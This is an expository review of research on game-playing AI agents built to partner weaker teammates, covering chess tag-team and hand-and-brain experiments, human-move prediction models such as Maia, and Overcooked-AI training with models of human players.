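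Modelling a weaker opponent can help an engine even when it has no partner. In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes networks trained further on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. The project reported a substantial gain in strength for its knight-odds program. That program is skilled only at beating weaker opponents, which is also what the trapping version of EXP does best.

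### A game with no weak opponent

In the tag team, "skill-compatible" means that a senior wins more than Leela does when weak players make about half the moves on both sides, which is broader than being good for the partner. Hamade and colleagues note in their discussion that some of the winning strategies help the weak partner while others force the weak opponent into errors. All three agents meet this broader definition. The narrower claim, that the senior leaves positions its partner can play better, has good support for EXP, weaker support for TREE, and no direct support for ATT.

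A control match could test the narrower claim by removing the opposing junior. EXP and Maia would play against a single engine, and Leela and Maia would play the same engine under the same coin tosses, so any advantage for EXP's team could not come from trapping a weak junior. The opponent could not be full-strength Leela, which would probably beat both teams so often that their scores would hardly differ. An engine against which Leela and Maia score about 50% would be more informative, provided neither senior had a model of its particular mistakes. The helping version of EXP would suit this match especially well because it already assumes that the other side has no weak member.

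In a study that asked a different question, Shoresh's teams of Leela and Maia faced Stockfish, which played alone and so had no weak teammate to exploit. The partners, Maia 1900 and Leela without search, were roughly equal in strength. Maia scored 40% alone and Leela 35%, but the team scored 54% when the trained network acted as manager, choosing between their moves whenever they disagreed. Since there was no weak opponent to exploit, the improvement came from combining the two players' moves. The team scored only about 50% when the manager was an expert chess engine that would have scored 94% by itself. Shoresh suggests that such a manager may fail to allow for the weaker players who will make the later moves, and Leela has the same fault as a senior.

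Shoresh then paired Maia with stronger Leela networks and strengthened Stockfish to match. At the smallest difference in strength, the trained manager still did slightly better than Leela alone, but at the larger differences neither it nor the chess engine did. An idealised manager that could simulate all the players still gained considerably, so Maia had something to contribute. However, these players did not adapt to each other, and the manager could leave Maia out of any decision. In a tag-team control, it could not do so because a coin toss would decide who moves.

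## Hand-and-brain chess: the strong player names a piece, the weak player moves it

In hand-and-brain chess, two teammates choose each move together. The brain, usually the stronger player, names a type of piece, such as "knight". The hand then decides which knight to move and where. The brain can give no other hint and must accept the hand's move.

The brain only narrows the options by naming a piece, and the weak player chooses the move, whereas a senior in the tag team makes about half of its team's moves. Both teams have a weak hand, so weak players make every move in the game.

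The variant is popular with both grandmasters and amateurs. ChessBase (2026) describes a game at that year's Prague chess festival in which Benjamin Gledura found a brilliant tactic that everyone else at the table had missed, including his partner. A brain who sees such a tactic can only name the first piece and hope the hand finds the right move. Hamade and colleagues cite grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's remark that, when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks moves that suit his partner even though they are not the best. The original video is no longer online, so the remark is available only second-hand.

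### Choosing a piece for someone else to move

Hamade and colleagues used Maia 1100 as the hand in both teams. It drew each move at random according to Maia's probabilities, so no brain could predict it exactly. Leela, TREE and ATT chose a move as usual and announced only the type of piece. ATT had a new version for this variant, trained on 10,000 hand-and-brain games. EXP needed a new rule:

*p* = argmaxₚ E[*w* | *m*], with *m* drawn from *D*ₚ

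Here *p* is a type of piece, *D*ₚ is the set of probabilities Maia gives to the possible moves with that type, and *w* is the team's chance of winning after the move. EXP names the piece type with the highest average chance of winning, which may not be the type that makes the best move.

A well-known opening trap illustrates the difference. White has played a pawn to e4, a knight to f3 and a bishop to c4. Black has played a pawn to e5 and a knight to c6, and has just moved that knight to d4. White's knight on f3 can take the black knight, which is a sound exchange, or the undefended pawn on e5. Taking the pawn is a mistake because Black's queen then moves to g5, attacking both the white knight and the pawn on g2.

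Suppose that White's chance of winning is 58% after taking the knight and 38% after taking the pawn, and that the hand, if told "knight", would fall for the trap and take the pawn 40% of the time. Saying "knight" then gives White a 0.6 × 58 + 0.4 × 38 = 50% chance of winning. If the hand's likely pawn moves are all quiet and worth about 54%, EXP chooses "pawn". Leela chooses "knight", because the best single move is a knight move. With these invented numbers, "pawn" is the better word whenever the risk of the mistake exceeds 20%, so EXP's choice would still be right if its 40% estimate were almost double the true risk.

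EXP uses Leela's evaluation of the position immediately after the hand's move. That evaluation assumes strong play by both sides from then on and doesn't account for the opposing hand's weakness, so EXP cannot deliberately set traps here as it did in the tag team. EXP also has no advantage in computation, since it searches 900 nodes (three moves for each of the six piece types, at 50 nodes per move) while Leela searches 1,500.

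### What each brain scored

The opposing team in every match had Leela as its brain and Maia 1100 as its hand.

| Brain for Maia 1100 | Win-share against the Leela team | Win-share alone in ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| TREE | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| EXP | 56.5% or 55.0% | – |
| ATT | 55.0% or 56.0% | 4.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| None (Maia plays unaided) | 40% | – |

EXP and ATT each have two figures because Hamade and colleagues' tables disagree. The main results give EXP 56.5% and ATT 55.0%, but a later table comparing different partners gives EXP 55.0% and ATT 56.0%. Each figure has a stated error of half a point, so it's unclear which of the two scores higher. TREE leads both by at least 3.5 points in each table. EXP has no score in ordinary chess because this version of it names pieces and doesn't produce moves.

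TREE's team is about 70 Elo points stronger than Leela's, which is about 70 points stronger than Maia without a brain. A superhuman engine that can only name pieces therefore adds little to a weak player's strength, and choosing a brain that suits the hand roughly doubles the gain.

TREE's lead also shows that an agent can outperform EXP, the "gold standard" agent. Both have an exact copy of the hand. EXP uses it faithfully for one move and then assumes strong play, while TREE uses it loosely but throughout its search. TREE assumes that everyone plays like Maia. In the tag team, this was wrong for about half the moves, because Leela or TREE itself made them. In hand-and-brain chess, Maia makes every move, although a brain restricts its choice. This probably explains why TREE does better here than in the tag team, while EXP does worse.

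### Agreement, blindsiding, correction and disagreement

The brain's word affects the game only if it changes what the hand plays. Hamade and colleagues compared the move the brain had in mind, the move Maia would have made without a brain, and the move it actually made, and sorted the turns into four kinds of interaction. All four can occur in the trap position if the brain wants to take the knight on d4 and says "knight":

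| Interaction | Move the hand would have made unaided | Move the hand makes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Takes the knight | Takes the knight |
| Blindsiding | Takes the pawn | Takes the pawn |
| Correction | A quiet pawn move | Takes the knight |
| Disagreement | A quiet pawn move | Takes the pawn |

In blindsiding, the hand plans a different move from the brain's but with the same type of piece, so naming the piece doesn't prevent it. In disagreement, the named piece rules out the hand's first choice, but the hand then picks a move other than the one the brain intended. In this example, the brain's instruction led the hand to replace a safe move with a blunder.

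The next table gives the share of turns for each interaction in the games between TREE's and Leela's teams. It also shows how many points of win probability the brain saved its hand and how many the opponents lost on their next move.

| Interaction | Share of turns: TREE (Leela) | Saving for the hand: TREE (Leela) | Opponents' next loss: TREE (Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 60% (44%) | 0 (0) | 3.4 (3.2) |
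| Blindsiding | 10% (15%) | 0 (0) | 3.8 (3.3) |
| Correction | 16% (20%) | 4.3 (5.4) | 4.8 (3.8) |
| Disagreement | 14% (21%) | −2.1 (−2.0) | 4.4 (4.0) |

The hand plays the brain's intended move in cases of agreement and correction. Together these make up 76% of turns for TREE and 64% for Leela, even though TREE's intended moves are weaker.

Hamade and colleagues tested whether a brain could do well simply by never disagreeing with the hand. They had Maia play without a brain, so that it always followed its own first choice, and it scored only 40% against Leela's team. They concluded that a strong brain's corrections more than make up for the damage its disagreements cause.

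### A better team whose brain helps less

Corrections reduce losses less for TREE's hand than for Leela's. The same is true on average over all turns, when the loss on the move the hand played is compared with the loss on the move it would have chosen without a brain.

| Brain | Loss on the move played | Loss on the hand's own choice | Saved by the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREE | 3.55 | 3.29 | −0.26 |
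| Leela, against TREE | 3.76 | 3.75 | −0.01 |
| EXP | 3.33 | 3.62 | 0.29 |
| Leela, against EXP | 3.44 | 3.40 | −0.04 |
| ATT | 3.50 | 3.43 | −0.07 |
| Leela, against ATT | 3.61 | 3.59 | −0.02 |

(The last column is the difference between the other two. Hamade and colleagues print −0.22 for TREE.)

EXP is the only brain that improves its hand's moves by this measure. Without a brain, EXP's hand would have lost 0.22 points more per move than Leela's, perhaps because EXP's team was ahead more often and had more to lose. EXP's choice of piece more than offsets this difference. EXP does not account for a weak opponent, so its team's score of 5 to 6.5 percentage points above even is also good evidence that a senior can win by helping its partner.

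TREE wins in the opposite way. Its choice of piece appears to make its hand's moves slightly worse, but its hand faces easier positions to begin with. Without a brain choosing the piece, TREE's hand would have lost 0.46 points less per move than Leela's hand. TREE's choices reduce this advantage by about half, to 0.21 points.

The averages may understate every brain's performance, because they do not match the results for the four interactions. Weighted by how often they occur, TREE's corrections and disagreements should produce a saving of 0.16 × 4.3 − 0.14 × 2.1, or about 0.39 points per move. The same calculation gives 0.66 for Leela. Both figures are about 0.65 higher than the corresponding averages, far more than rounding could explain.

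With Maia 1100 as the brain, the average saving was −0.65, almost exactly the size of this gap. It is also strange that Maia did much worse with a copy of itself as its brain than with no brain. If the brain drew a piece type from Maia's probabilities and the hand then drew a move with that piece, the team would play each move exactly as often as Maia does alone. Both oddities would make sense if the unaided Maia always played its most likely move, while the hand drew moves at random and so played worse.

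If that is right, TREE does help its hand, but on either calculation it helps by about a quarter of a point per move less than Leela does, so its advantage must come from something other than this help.

Hamade and colleagues found that the opposing team loses 4.8 points on its next move after a correction by TREE, compared with 3.8 after one by Leela, and they interpret this as a sign that TREE sets traps. TREE's opponents also lose more after each of the other interactions. But the two teams face different positions, and in the tag team most of TREE's apparent skill at setting traps disappeared when it and Leela chose moves in the same positions. TREE may therefore gain less from particular traps than from steering the game towards positions that its opponents handle badly.

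### A manager that chooses between two moves

When Leela names the piece and Maia, standing in for the human, moves it, the team plays better than Maia alone but much worse than Leela alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, distinguish two standards for such teams. If *P* is performance, *H* the human and *A* the AI, then augmentation is *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*) and synergy is *P*(*H* + *A*) − max{*P*(*H*), *P*(*A*)}. By these definitions, the Leela–Maia team shows augmentation but no synergy.

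Shoresh's experiment divided the work in a third way. Maia and Leela each proposed a complete move and a manager chose between them, so neither player had to finish a choice the other had begun. The team achieved synergy with the trained network as manager, scoring 54.4%, compared with 40.0% for Maia, the better of the two alone. When the manager chose at random, the team's score fell between those of the two players. With an idealised manager that could simulate both players and the opponent, the team scored 79.9%.

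The trained manager saw the position but not the two proposed moves. Shoresh looked for signs that it had learned to predict those moves and found none. The manager had apparently learned in which kinds of position each player does better, and this gained it 14.4 points over Maia alone. It could therefore be useful without predicting individual moves, although the idealised manager's score suggests that a manager that could predict them would gain much more.

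### People as partners

Neither Shoresh nor Hamade and colleagues tested people. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* reports hand-and-brain games with human players, but it examines when people change roles, not which engine makes the best partner. The researchers recruited 21 players aged 18 to 29 from a local chess club. Each practised on four positions and then played a full game against a computer opponent rated close to their own level. Before every move, the player chose to be the hand or the brain, and Maia 1500 took the other role. The players were told that their partner was an AI, but not which one or how strong it was.

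The players won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, a win-share of 71%. This is weak evidence of Maia's value as a partner, because nobody played the same opponents without it, and Maia was much stronger than the weakest participants. The players acted as hand on 609 of 1,167 moves and as brain on 558. They changed roles on 405 moves, or about one in three.

Moves were worse after a change of role, losing an average of 79 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), compared with 60 when the player kept the same role. After allowing for differences between players, the expected loss was an estimated 29% higher. Changing roles may not have caused the mistakes, since people may switch when they are already in difficulty. Positions before the two kinds of turn did not clearly differ on a measure of how critical they were, but that measure can't account for how hard a particular person found the position.

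In interviews, several players said they reasoned much as EXP does. One chose to be the brain to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another called the role "double thinking", because it meant choosing a piece and predicting what the AI would do with it, and went back to being the hand when time was short. Players judged how their partner would play from very little evidence. One changed strategy after an early move by Maia lost a knight, and another chose to be the hand to see whether Maia would notice a piece under attack.

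These reactions matter for an engine that plays weaker moves to suit its partner. A human hand may take an odd choice of piece for incompetence, whereas trust plays no part in Maia's moves. One player became convinced that the AI was deliberately playing worse as the game went on. On average, players rated their trust in it at 3 out of 6 and their satisfaction at 2.7. If a human hand reacted to TREE this way and began to second-guess it, the team might lose some of the advantage TREE has with Maia.

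No one appears to have tested people as partners for TREE, EXP, ATT or another chess engine built for a weaker teammate. A limited search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no such experiment. Studies of human-AI chess teams are rare. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of related studies from 2023 to 2026, and only seven of those groups evaluated whether humans and AI do better together.

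People more often meet such programs as opponents or advisers. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested Allie, a program that imitates human play, online against people rated from 1000 to 2600. It matched their strength to within 49 Elo points on average. INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment that compared kinds of AI advice among about 300 players from 55 countries.

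A direct test would give human hands of similar strength either TREE or Leela as their brain, without telling them which, and have the teams play each other. If TREE's team really scored 60%, as it does with Maia, about 200 games would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The role-switching study had only 21 games, so chance alone could shift a win-share by around 9 points.

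## Chess partners the agent was not built for

So far, the chess agents had an exact copy of the junior they played with. Nobody has an exact copy of a person, so Hamade and colleagues also paired their seniors with unfamiliar juniors. They changed the junior's skill level, then its individual habits, and finally its method of choosing moves.

Leela remained the opposing senior, and both teams had the same junior. A senior with a wrong partner model therefore misjudged both its partner and an opponent. As before, Leela would score 50% in the senior's place, so a senior that scores less would have done better with no partner model.

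### A junior of different strength

Hamade and colleagues built a second set of seniors the same way, but with Maia 1900, the strongest version of Maia, instead of Maia 1100. They then tested both sets with both juniors.

| Game and senior | Maia 1100 as junior, senior built for 1100 | Maia 1100 as junior, senior built for 1900 | Maia 1900 as junior, senior built for 1900 | Maia 1900 as junior, senior built for 1100 |
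|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag team, TREE | 56.5% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| Tag team, EXP | 66.5% | 55.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Tag team, ATT | 55.0% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 51.5% |
| Hand and brain, TREE | 60.0% | 57.0% | 58.0% | 52.5% |
| Hand and brain, EXP | 55.0% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 45.5% |
| Hand and brain, ATT | 56.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 37.5% |

When paired with Maia 1100, the seniors built for Maia 1900 all beat Leela's team, although TREE's lead of one point in the tag team is only two standard errors. Of the six seniors built for Maia 1100, three lost when paired with Maia 1900. A correct model of the partner doesn't guarantee a gain either, since TREE with the right model of Maia 1900 only matched Leela's team in the tag team.

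Hamade and colleagues suggest that the seniors built for Maia 1100 take more risks. Such a senior plays weaker moves that work if the opposing junior blunders in reply. If that junior is Maia 1900 and it replies correctly, the senior has made a bad move. A senior built for Maia 1900 sets fewer traps, so it misses some chances against Maia 1100, but missing them does not worsen its position.

This explanation fits EXP in the tag team, where it won more through traps than through help. It doesn't explain EXP's 45.5% in hand-and-brain chess, because there EXP doesn't account for the opposing hand's mistakes. EXP may be too cautious in that game, avoiding the best piece because it predicts that the hand will misplay it, when Maia 1900 would have found the right move.

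Another explanation covers both games. Leela assumes strong play throughout, so it makes no allowance for a weak partner. A senior built for Maia 1900 but paired with Maia 1100 makes too little allowance, but still more than Leela does. A senior built for Maia 1100 but paired with Maia 1900 makes too much, and can easily do worse than Leela.

A simple formula illustrates this. Suppose a junior needs an allowance of *n*, the senior makes an allowance of *x*, and their team gains *x*(2*n* − *x*) over a team with Leela as the senior. Leela makes no allowance, so its gain is zero, and the gain is greatest when *x* = *n*. Suppose Maia 1100 needs an allowance of 10, Maia 1900 needs 4, and each senior makes the allowance its own junior needs. The senior built for Maia 1900 then gains 4 × 16 = 64 with Maia 1100, out of a possible 100. The senior built for Maia 1100 gains 10 × (8 − 10) = −20 with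 Maia 1900, out of a possible 16. Under this formula, a senior that makes too small an allowance still gains something, but an allowance of more than twice what the junior needs does harm.

The six results for seniors that overrated their junior fit this pattern, as each lies between 50% and the score of the senior built for that junior. But EXP's results in the tag team show that a partner model captures more than a general level of skill. With the right model, EXP gains 16.5 points when paired with Maia 1100 and 15.5 with Maia 1900. According to the formula, the two juniors would need almost the same allowance, so swapping the models should barely lower EXP's scores. Swapping them actually lowers the scores by 11.5 and 12.5 points, so most of EXP's advantage must come from predicting the junior's particular moves.

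ATT's 37.5% is the worst result in the table and the hardest to explain. Hamade and colleagues found that all versions of ATT choose similar moves, yet the two versions' scores are 16.5 points apart with Maia 1900 as the hand. The version that scored 37.5% also scored 56% with Maia 1100, so the low score isn't simply the result of a bad brain. Hamade and colleagues report no repeat training runs for this version, so the 37.5% needs confirming before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

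### Individual players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg expected that better models might reveal differences between players with the same rating. Hamade and colleagues tested how much such differences matter by using juniors that imitate particular people. Each junior was a copy of Maia trained further on one Lichess player's games.

The tests began with two players, rated 1650 and 1950. With these juniors, EXP scored 57% and 53% respectively when it used the generic Maia 1900 as its model, and 68% and 66.5% when it used the player's own model. Each figure has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the 53% could be no better than an even score. The generic model was rated 250 points above the first player and within 50 points of the second, yet EXP did no better with the second when it used that model.

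TREE did worse with the more accurate model. Its score fell from 52.5% to 51.5% with the weaker player and from 52% to 46.5% with the stronger one. This may be because TREE also uses the model to evaluate positions, whereas EXP uses Leela for that. Further training on one person's games could make the model better at predicting that person's moves but worse at evaluating positions.

A larger test used 23 randomly selected players rated between 1400 and 1900. EXP used the generic Maia closest to each player's rating, and each pairing played 3,000 games. EXP's median score was 53.3%, a lead of about 23 Elo points, compared with 119 when it had an exact model of Maia 1100. EXP won by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the players. Chance would produce about one such result among 23 players, so the advantage is real but small. For the other five, the standard error of up to 0.9 percentage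 points is too large to show whether EXP had a slight advantage or none.

Even with a personal model of a human partner, EXP would probably not score 68% alongside that person. It reached that score because its model and its junior were the same program. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on chess engines guided by models of human play, reports that further training on one player's games improves move prediction by 4 to 5 percentage points and needs at least 5,000 of those games. With about 1,000 games, the generic Maia often predicts better than the personal model. A personal model would still miss many moves, so EXP's score would probably fall between its generic and tailored results.

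### Equal strength but a different style

For the hardest test, Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish 8 until it played about as well as Maia 1100. They called this junior SFW and let it search only 25 nodes per move. SFW has no neural network, and it rarely chose the same moves as any of the other engines they compared.

Every senior scored below 50% when paired with the junior it was not built for. With SFW, EXP built for Maia 1100 scored 44%, while EXP built for SFW scored 55%. EXP built for SFW did about as poorly with Maia 1100, scoring 43.5%. ATT built for Maia 1100 scored 44% with SFW, and ATT built for SFW scored 48.5% with Maia 1100.

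Using an incorrect model of the partner was therefore worse than using no model. EXP estimated SFW's strength roughly correctly but predicted the wrong mistakes. It gave up good moves to provoke blunders that SFW didn't make, and it left SFW in positions that would have been easy only for Maia.

Even the right model added only 5 points with SFW, compared with 16.5 with Maia, possibly because a brief search helps SFW avoid many of the simple traps that catch Maia, which doesn't search.

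The next table shows how much of EXP's gain above 50% remained in each tag-team test.

| EXP's model of the junior | Actual junior | Score | Score with the right model | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1900 | Model of a player rated 1650 | 57% | 68% | 39% |
| Maia 1900 | Maia 1100 | 55% | 66.5% | 30% |
| Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | 53% | 65.5% | 19% |
| Maia 1900 | Model of a player rated 1950 | 53% | 66.5% | 18% |
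| SFW | Maia 1100 | 43.5% | 66.5% | −39% |
| Maia 1100 | SFW | 44% | 55% | −120% |

The 23 players are missing because Hamade and colleagues did not build an EXP for each of them. If tailored versions would have scored between 66.5% and 68% with them, as they did with the two players, the generic models kept about a fifth of the gain.

EXP loses most of its advantage when the model is not exact, but it keeps a small lead if both the model and the junior imitate human play. Maia learned from human games, so people resemble it much more than SFW does. The results with individual players are therefore the better guide to what EXP might achieve with a person.

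### Models that take the rating as an input

Each of the nine original Maia networks predicts best near its own rating. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly the predictions get worse farther from that rating. Maia 1100 correctly predicted 51.5% of moves by players rated up to 1600 but only 45.9% by players above 2000. For the same two groups, Maia 1900 predicted 48.5% and 53.2%. Because the networks learned independently, one may predict the right move, the network for the next rating level a terrible mistake, and the one after that the right move again.

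Maia-2 is a single network that receives the position and the ratings of both players, each in one of 11 categories. It first converts the position into a set of features, which record where particular patterns occur on the board. An attention mechanism then decides how much weight to give each feature. The ratings affect this step by changing its *query*, the vector that determines which features receive attention:

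*Q*\* = *Q* + (*e*ₐ ⊕ *e*ₒ)*W*

Here *Q* is the query computed from the position, *e*ₐ and *e*ₒ are learned vectors for the ratings of the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and *W* is a learned matrix. The same position can therefore lead to different predictions for a player rated 1200 and one rated 1900.

Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2 predicted 53.3% of moves on average across three rating groups, compared with 51.4% for Maia 1500, the best single version of the original. The improvement is smaller over a method that uses the original version closest to each player's rating. In a later test on fast games, that method predicted 51.6% of moves and Maia-2 predicted 52.0%.

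The bigger change is in consistency. As the rating rises, Maia-2 gives the best move a steadily higher probability in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the original Maia. This would help a senior that knows its partner's rating only roughly, because a small error in the rating would be less likely to reverse a prediction.

Maia-2's predicted move changed in at most 22% of positions when the player's own rating was changed, and in at most 6% when the opponent's was. The original Maia networks probably disagree with each other more often because they were trained separately. But if they differ by a roughly similar amount, EXP still predicted most of its junior's moves correctly when it used the wrong version of Maia, even though it lost 70% to 80% of its gain. A partner model's average accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to its value to a senior, which depends on the few positions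 where a wrong prediction changes the senior's choice.

Maia-2 retains information about the position even when it plays weakly. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed across ratings. They then studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest ratings but finds the best move at the highest. Retraining only the last layer raised its share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

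A human beginner may make the same blunder because they didn't notice the threat. The reason for the blunder doesn't matter when the senior only has to predict the next move, but it could matter in hand-and-brain chess, where a person who hears "queen" may look again and see the threat.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced the next version, Maia-3. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and also sees the seven previous positions. Instead of rating categories, it uses a continuous scale. For a rating *k*, it mixes two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000:

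*e*ₖ = *γe*_weak + (1 − *γ*)*e*_strong, with *γ* = (5000 − *k*)/5000

A rating of 1100 gives a mixture of 78% weak and 22% strong, and a rating of 1900 gives 62% weak and 38% strong. Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of moves in fast Lichess games, 5.1 percentage points more than Maia-2. The best earlier result was 55.9%, by the program Allie with search. No model can approach 100%, because the same person doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

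A model with the right rating may still mispredict the moves of a player who is short of time. Maia-3's training and test data both excluded moves made after either player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) tested Maia-3 on games from May 2026. It predicted 57.5% of moves under similar restrictions, but 55.5% when the test included time trouble and other speeds of play.

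They also trained two nearly identical networks and gave the clock times to only one. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves. The network with the clock blundered on 11.4%, and the one without it on 9.5%. A senior that used the network without the clock would underestimate how often its partner blunders when time is short.

Other researchers are trying to model style separately from strength. *Matilda* describes a representation of individual style that is meant to be independent of rating, but it is for players rated above 2500, who are unlikely to be the weaker partner. It also reports that another system, Maia4All, can predict an individual's moves from about 20 of their games. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) uses written prompts to steer a chess model, including the openings it plays. Either approach could give a senior more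 information about its partner than a rating does.

No one appears to have used these newer models to build a chess partner. Tang and colleagues put that task outside the scope of their work. Monroe and colleagues cite Hamade and colleagues for using models of human play to study cooperation in chess, but those experiments, like Shoresh's, used the original Maia. It is therefore unknown whether the rise in prediction accuracy from about 52% to 57% would make a senior a better partner.

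### Choosing a model for an uncertain partner

The cross-skill scores show which version of EXP to choose when the junior could be either Maia 1100 or Maia 1900. Let *p* be the probability that the junior is Maia 1900. In the tag team, EXP built for Maia 1100 scores 66.5 − 13.5*p* on average, and EXP built for Maia 1900 scores 55 + 10.5*p*. EXP built for Maia 1900 is therefore the better choice when *p* is above about 48%.

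The same calculation gives TREE 39% in the tag team and 35% in hand-and-brain chess, and gives EXP 27% in hand-and-brain chess. It gives ATT 67% in the tag team and 11% in hand-and-brain chess, though the 11% depends on the doubtful score of 37.5%. If the two juniors are equally likely, assuming the stronger one is better in five of the six cases, although EXP gains only half a point from it in the tag team.

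The argument for assuming a more skilled partner is stronger if avoiding a bad result matters most. The seniors built for Maia 1900 never scored below 50% with either version of Maia, while those built for Maia 1100 fell as low as 37.5%. But a designer who assumes far too much skill ends up with Leela and gains nothing. Hamade and colleagues tested only two skill levels, so their results do not show how a senior built for Maia 1900 would do with a beginner much weaker than Maia 1100.

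EXP's results with SFW show that assuming a more skilled partner does not protect the agent against a difference in style. If some of the partner's games are available, the designer can test the model's predictions on them and use an ordinary engine if the predictions are poor.

Another possible remedy is to train the senior with many different juniors. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), which applies the senior-junior method to text, suggests varying the junior's competence and style so that the senior learns to work with a wider range of partners, but its experiments used a single fixed junior. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also used one junior, an unchanged copy of the model the senior started from.

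## Overcooked: training against a model of human players

The chess seniors appear to have played only with other programs. Five years earlier, Carroll and colleagues had trained an agent with a model of human players and tested it with real people in Overcooked-AI, their simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Much of the later research on human-AI teams also uses Overcooked-AI.

Two cooks work in a small kitchen divided into tiles. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while it cooks, put the soup in a dish and take it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, whoever delivers it, and a game lasts 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or "interact" with whatever it is facing, for example by picking up an onion. Both cooks act at once and can't walk through each other, so each has to predict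 what its partner is doing at that moment as well as what it will do later.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, most of them to make either movement or the division of work difficult.

| Kitchen | Layout | What the cooks must coordinate | Human games used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | A small open room with one pot | Moving without colliding | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas, each with all that a cook needs | Dividing the work so that each cook does what is quickest from their side | 17 |
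| Coordination Ring | A small ring-shaped path | Travelling between opposite corners without blocking each other | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Two separate areas, neither of them complete | Passing items across, because neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | A larger ring around a long central counter | Passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round | 15 |

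### Two models from the same pool of players

The human games came from pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game lasted about 1,200 steps. Carroll and colleagues discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone. The minimum score ranged from 150 points in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages. The remaining games therefore come from fairly competent teams and don't represent everyone who played.

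For each kitchen, the researchers randomly split the games in half, training the partner model on one half and the human proxy on the other. Each model learned from about eight games, or roughly 15,000 recorded decisions, while each of the original Maia networks learned from millions of chess games.

Carroll and colleagues gave the models 64 hand-picked facts about the kitchen instead of a full map, to help them generalise from so little data. These included the direction and distance to the other cook, the nearest onion and dish, and the nearest pot in each stage of cooking. The cloned players still got stuck sometimes, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made a model take a random action after three steps in the same position.

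The researchers trained five versions of each model, then chose one partner model and one proxy by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher. A clone usually plays a little worse than the people it imitates, so this made the difference between model and proxy more like the difference between a model and a person. In the first three kitchens, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average human. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they did much worse.

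The proxy is still easier to predict than a person would be. It uses the same type of network as the partner model, receives the same 64 facts and learned from the same group of players, so the two are likely to share many mistakes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the partner model is very likely closer to the proxy than to a real human.

### Making the partner part of the kitchen

The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting its policy towards those that lead to more reward. When the partner model controlled the other cook, the agent's training treated that cook as part of the kitchen, much like a pot that takes 20 steps to cook. If *s* is the state of the kitchen, *a* the agent's action and *h* the partner's, the probability of reaching the next state *s*′ is

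*T*′(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ*ₕ* *π*(*h* | *s*) · *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *h*)

*T* describes the rules of the game, and *π*(*h* | *s*) is the probability that the partner model takes action *h* in state *s*. Once *π* is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-player problem whose ideal solution is the best response to the model.

An agent trained with the model from the start usually learned to do little. The cloned cook could make soup by itself, so the agent collected reward without developing the skills to do better. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting with self-play and gradually replacing the agent's copy of itself with the model. In Cramped Room, the share of self-play fell steadily from 100% at 500,000 steps to zero at 3 million. Forced Coordination needed no self-play, because an agent that does nothing in that layout gets no reward.

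They compared this model-trained agent with two agents that had never encountered human play. One learned by self-play alone. The other came from *population-based training*, in which several agents learn by playing with one another, and a copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, regularly replaces the worst. The population had only three members, all with the same type of network. They also tested the cloned player as an agent, to see whether imitating people is enough. The final comparison was with the gold-standard agent, which trained with the proxy itself.

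### Scores with the proxy

Carroll and colleagues found broadly the same order in all five kitchens. With the proxy as partner, the self-play and population-based agents scored lowest, the cloned player generally came next, and the model-trained agent came closest to the gold standard. In the notation used earlier, *S* < *M* < *G*. Two self-play agents playing together usually scored higher than the gold standard.

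The self-play agent was bound to score lower with the proxy than with a copy of itself, because the proxy is a weaker cook. But the gold-standard agent did much better with the same partner, so part of the drop comes from how the self-play agent plays. The cloned player's low score shows that imitating people is not enough to make an agent a good partner for them. The clone repeats human inefficiencies that the model-trained agent can work around.

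The Asymmetric Advantages layout is a partial exception. Its two sides suit different jobs, so Carroll and colleagues tested the agent on each. On one side, the model-trained agent had learned poorly and left most of the hard work to the cloned cook. On the other, the agent and the proxy outscored a pair of self-play agents, which suggests that reinforcement learning had trouble mastering the role the proxy was playing. A self-play agent's score with its own copy is therefore not always the highest a team can score.

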